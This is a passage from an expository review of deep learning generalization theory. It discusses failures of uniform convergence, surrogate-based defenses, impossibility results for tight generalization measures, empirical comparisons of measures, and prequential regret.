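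They found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell whether a point in 1,000 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.1. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, and the trained network misclassified all the moved points. But its error on random new points fell steadily with more training data. They conjecture that SGD generally finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but slightly distorted around the training points. How often this matters is unclear, because when they gave the outer sphere a radius of 2, the network classified the moved points perfectly.

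### Which bounds the theorem covers

The theorem covers VC-dimension bounds, the norm-based bounds, and PAC-Bayes bounds converted from a noisy network to a deterministic one. Nagarajan and Kolter show that the usual conversions limit the gap between empirical and population risk in both directions, even though the final formula covers only one. The theorem would not apply to a truly one-sided bound, because the empirical risk on S′ is higher than the population risk. But they consider it difficult to make existing techniques one-sided.

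Compression bounds for the trained classifier itself have the same problem. Suppose every model that training returns has a true error of at most ε. Any fixed model with an error this low gets all n examples in a random dataset wrong with probability at most εⁿ. Fewer than 2^(L+1) such models have descriptions of L bits or less, so the chance that any of them gets all of S′ wrong is less than 2^(L+1) εⁿ. Since the trained model does get all of S′ wrong, its description almost certainly takes at least about n log₂(1/ε) bits. For ε = 1%, this is 6.6 bits per training example, so the compression bound on its error can't be lower than about 99%.

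In these examples, the trained classifier therefore has no short description in any code fixed beforehand, but a very similar classifier does. Setting the linear classifier's noise weights to zero leaves only a few weights and keeps the test error low. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that this smaller classifier has a nonvacuous bound, but object that the bound would not fully explain why the original generalizes. A PAC-Bayes bound for a stochastic classifier can also be nonvacuous if the posterior's center leaves out the noise weights and the prior is suitable. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that earlier researchers may have obtained good bounds for noisy and compressed networks by suppressing a component similar to the noise weights. This would fit Dziugaite and Roy's second optimization, which moved the posterior's center away from the SGD weights, but Nagarajan and Kolter did not test this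 explanation.

The result is a serious problem for the Occam account's first claim if that claim is about the exact function that training returns, but much less of one if it is about what the network does on typical inputs.

### Explaining the gap through a surrogate

A LessWrong post, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, calls the result a devastating blow to this line of research. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, had a more constructive response. They divide the gap of the trained model h by introducing a surrogate Q:

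R(h) − R̂(h) = [R(h) − R(Q)] + [R(Q) − R̂(Q)] + [R̂(Q) − R̂(h)]

Only the middle term needs uniform convergence, and Q can be simpler than h. One way to construct Q is to keep part of the information in the training set, redraw the rest from its true distribution, and train again. On average, Q then has the same population risk as h, so the first term is zero.

Negrea and colleagues model their main example on Nagarajan and Kolter's. The inputs are strings of bits, and the label indicates whether at most half of the bits are 1. The learner is wrong only on the complements of its training inputs, which are the same strings with every bit flipped. To construct the surrogate, Negrea and colleagues redraw the first k bits of each training input. The surrogate's rare errors then no longer fall on the complements of the actual training set. For 50,000 inputs of 1,000 bits each, redrawing 30 bits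 lowers their bound on the average gap to about 0.2%.

They also analyze linear regression with more features than examples, using the model fitted to noiseless labels as the surrogate. A later correction restricted this result to the conditions under which Bartlett and colleagues had already proved good generalization.

The reply shows that uniform convergence, when applied to a surrogate, can explain most of the gap in cases where it fails for the trained model itself. But building these surrogates requires knowing the data distribution, so they help to analyze artificial examples and can't certify a real network. Bazinet and colleagues made a related idea practical by measuring how often the surrogate and the original disagree. The surrogate must also keep some information about the training set. Negrea and colleagues point out that if it keeps none, the formula reduces to the gap being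 equal to itself.

### One model from two learners

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that a bound computed only from the training set and the learned model can't be uniformly tight when the model class is rich compared with the amount of data. A uniformly tight bound is close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every distribution. If the class has VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples, any estimate of the true error is off by about 1/8 or more for many combinations of algorithm and distribution.

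The proof compares two learners. Take d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and choose the true labeling at random. The first learner returns one preset labeling whenever it fits the training set. Here that labeling is the true one, so the learner's error is zero. The second learner chooses at random among all the labelings that fit. At least half of the inputs are missing from its training set, and it gets about half of those wrong, so its error is at least about 25%. Yet any given pair of training set and model is equally likely under both learners. An estimate based only on the training set and the model can't reflect which learner was used, so it must be off by at least 12.5 percentage points for one of them.

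In this case, a compression bound is valid for both learners but too high to be useful for the one that makes no errors. With n examples and d = 2n, describing a random labeling takes about 2n bits, so the bound is 1 − 2^−2, or 75%, for both.

An error estimate can still be unreliable even if it also uses a full description of the learning algorithm. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns some functions well from limited data, there are other distributions on which no one can reliably estimate its error. One of their examples uses weighted sums of the inputs modulo a prime. With 11 possible labels, any two different functions of this type disagree on ten-elevenths of the inputs, so a learned model is either perfect or almost always wrong. For algorithms that favor a certain subset of these functions, every estimate misses the true error by at least 0.45 with a probability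 of more than 40%, whereas choosing between "perfect" and "almost always wrong" by coin flip fails 50% of the time.

A bound needs an assumption about the data or the algorithm to avoid these results. The assumption can be that the data come from a specified set of natural distributions for which the bound is tight, or that the algorithm cannot learn the kinds of function families used in the proof. Held-out bounds are unaffected because they use additional data. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that uniform tightness may not matter to everyone, since anyone can check whether a bound is tight in a particular case.

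Sterkenburg and colleagues objected that compression bounds are tight only under an assumption about the learning problem. Gastpar and colleagues proved that no bound of this type can be tight without some such assumption.

### Comparing measures across networks

A loose bound can still rank networks correctly. If three networks have errors of 2%, 4% and 8% and bounds of 30%, 40% and 60%, the bounds are far too high but in the right order. Bounds within 3 percentage points of the true errors can still put networks with errors of 2% and 3% in the wrong order. Proving that a bound is valid doesn't show that it ranks networks correctly, because the true error can lie anywhere below the bound. Researchers need experiments to find out which measures rank networks well.

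*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) evaluated over 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks, trained while systematically varying common settings. Some measures looked promising, while others failed surprisingly. Bazinet and colleagues cite this study as evidence that norm-based measures sometimes correlate negatively with generalization.

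*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) mainly criticizes this study for averaging over many settings, which can hide failures. It examines each setting separately, using 24 measures and 1.6 million ranking evaluations. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of changing the amount of training data, but every one of the 24 always predicted the wrong direction in at least one setting. Even a measure of a genuine cause of generalization could fail this demanding test if a change in the settings also altered another cause.

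In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) looked for small training changes that barely affect test error but greatly affect generalization measures. For a ResNet-50 trained on Fashion-MNIST, switching from SGD with momentum to Adam lowered the path norm from as much as 100,000 to about 0.1. Reducing Adam's learning rate tenfold raised it back to 100,000 or more. A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but it had almost the same value for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is much harder.

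The marginal-likelihood bound of Valle-Pérez and Louis ranked the three datasets correctly. It is also stable, but only because it ignores the optimizer and learning rate. Stability alone is little reason to prefer a measure, since measures based on the number of weights were also stable, even though they ignore the labels.

Zhang and Louis also criticize the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues. They found that the compressed network's training error was large and followed its test error. They also found that the complexity term stayed almost constant as the training set grew and was similarly flat for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They conclude that the bound may reflect the quality of the compression more than the reason the original network generalizes. The training error result supports this conclusion. The flat complexity term is weaker evidence, because Zhang and Louis fixed the number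 of coordinates in each comparison, and that number largely determines the length of the compressed file. When Lotfi and colleagues searched for the best number of coordinates, the CIFAR-10 file was three times as long as the MNIST file.

### Prequential regret

Yang and colleagues report the strongest recent correlation between a measure and the generalization gap. Their measure, the prequential regret, is the prequential code length of the training labels minus the finished network's loss on them. They computed it for 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, varying depth, batch size and other settings. Its correlation with the gap was above 0.9 on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.92 for the gap in both loss and classification error. The best competing measure, which estimates how much information the network retains about its inputs and training set, reached 0.84 for loss and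 0.72 for error.

The correlation should be high because regret in prequential coding is close to a direct measurement of the generalization gap. The network encodes each block of labels before training on it, so its loss on that block is a test loss. The regret per example is therefore roughly the average test loss over the course of training minus the final training loss. Most of these test losses are measured with smaller training sets than the final one.

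Yang and colleagues also prove that the expected regret is at least as large as the expected description length of the trained weights. The code that defines this length depends on how often training would produce each setting of the weights if the inputs stayed fixed and the labels varied. No one can compute it for a real network. The theorem assumes that the weights have finite precision and that the regret isn't negative. Its main condition is that the trained network gives the actual training labels at least as high a probability as they have given only the inputs, the trained weights, and the process that generates the data and weights.

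This condition fails for networks that fit their training data poorly. Three of the CIFAR-100 networks, with training accuracy below 25%, had negative regret. Taken literally, the condition also fails if training always fits every label, because the inputs and weights then determine the labels, while the network gives them a probability slightly below 1. The second failure is mild, since adding the finished network's total training loss to the regret restores the inequality.

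A larger problem is that the generalization bound Yang and colleagues derive from the regret is vacuous. It applies to a fixed collection of examples, randomly divided into m for training and n for testing. The proof includes a term for the information needed to specify the division, and that term alone makes the bound vacuous. Suppose a network gets every training example right and every test example wrong. Only one possible division matches this pattern of errors, and that division has probability 1 divided by the number of possible divisions. The bound rules out only patterns less probable than this, so it never rules out a test error of 100%. The same is true of their version for randomized training. The case for prequential regret therefore depends on the correlation.

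### From correlation to cause

A measure can correlate with the generalization gap because both depend on the same training settings. For example, if a stronger penalty on large weights reduces both the gap and the norm of the weights, the two will be correlated even if the norm has no effect on the gap. A better test is to change the measure while keeping everything else the same.

In networks with normalization layers, multiplying the weights by a constant can leave the function unchanged. Zhang and Louis prove that in such networks, training with exponentially growing learning rates and matching changes to the weight penalty produces the same function at every step as ordinary training, but with much larger weights. The test error is identical, so the size of the weights can't determine it.

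Description length is harder to test, because the length of a function's shortest description can't change much unless the function changes too. The experiments with shuffled pixels and with scattered classes both have this problem, since each changed more than the description length.
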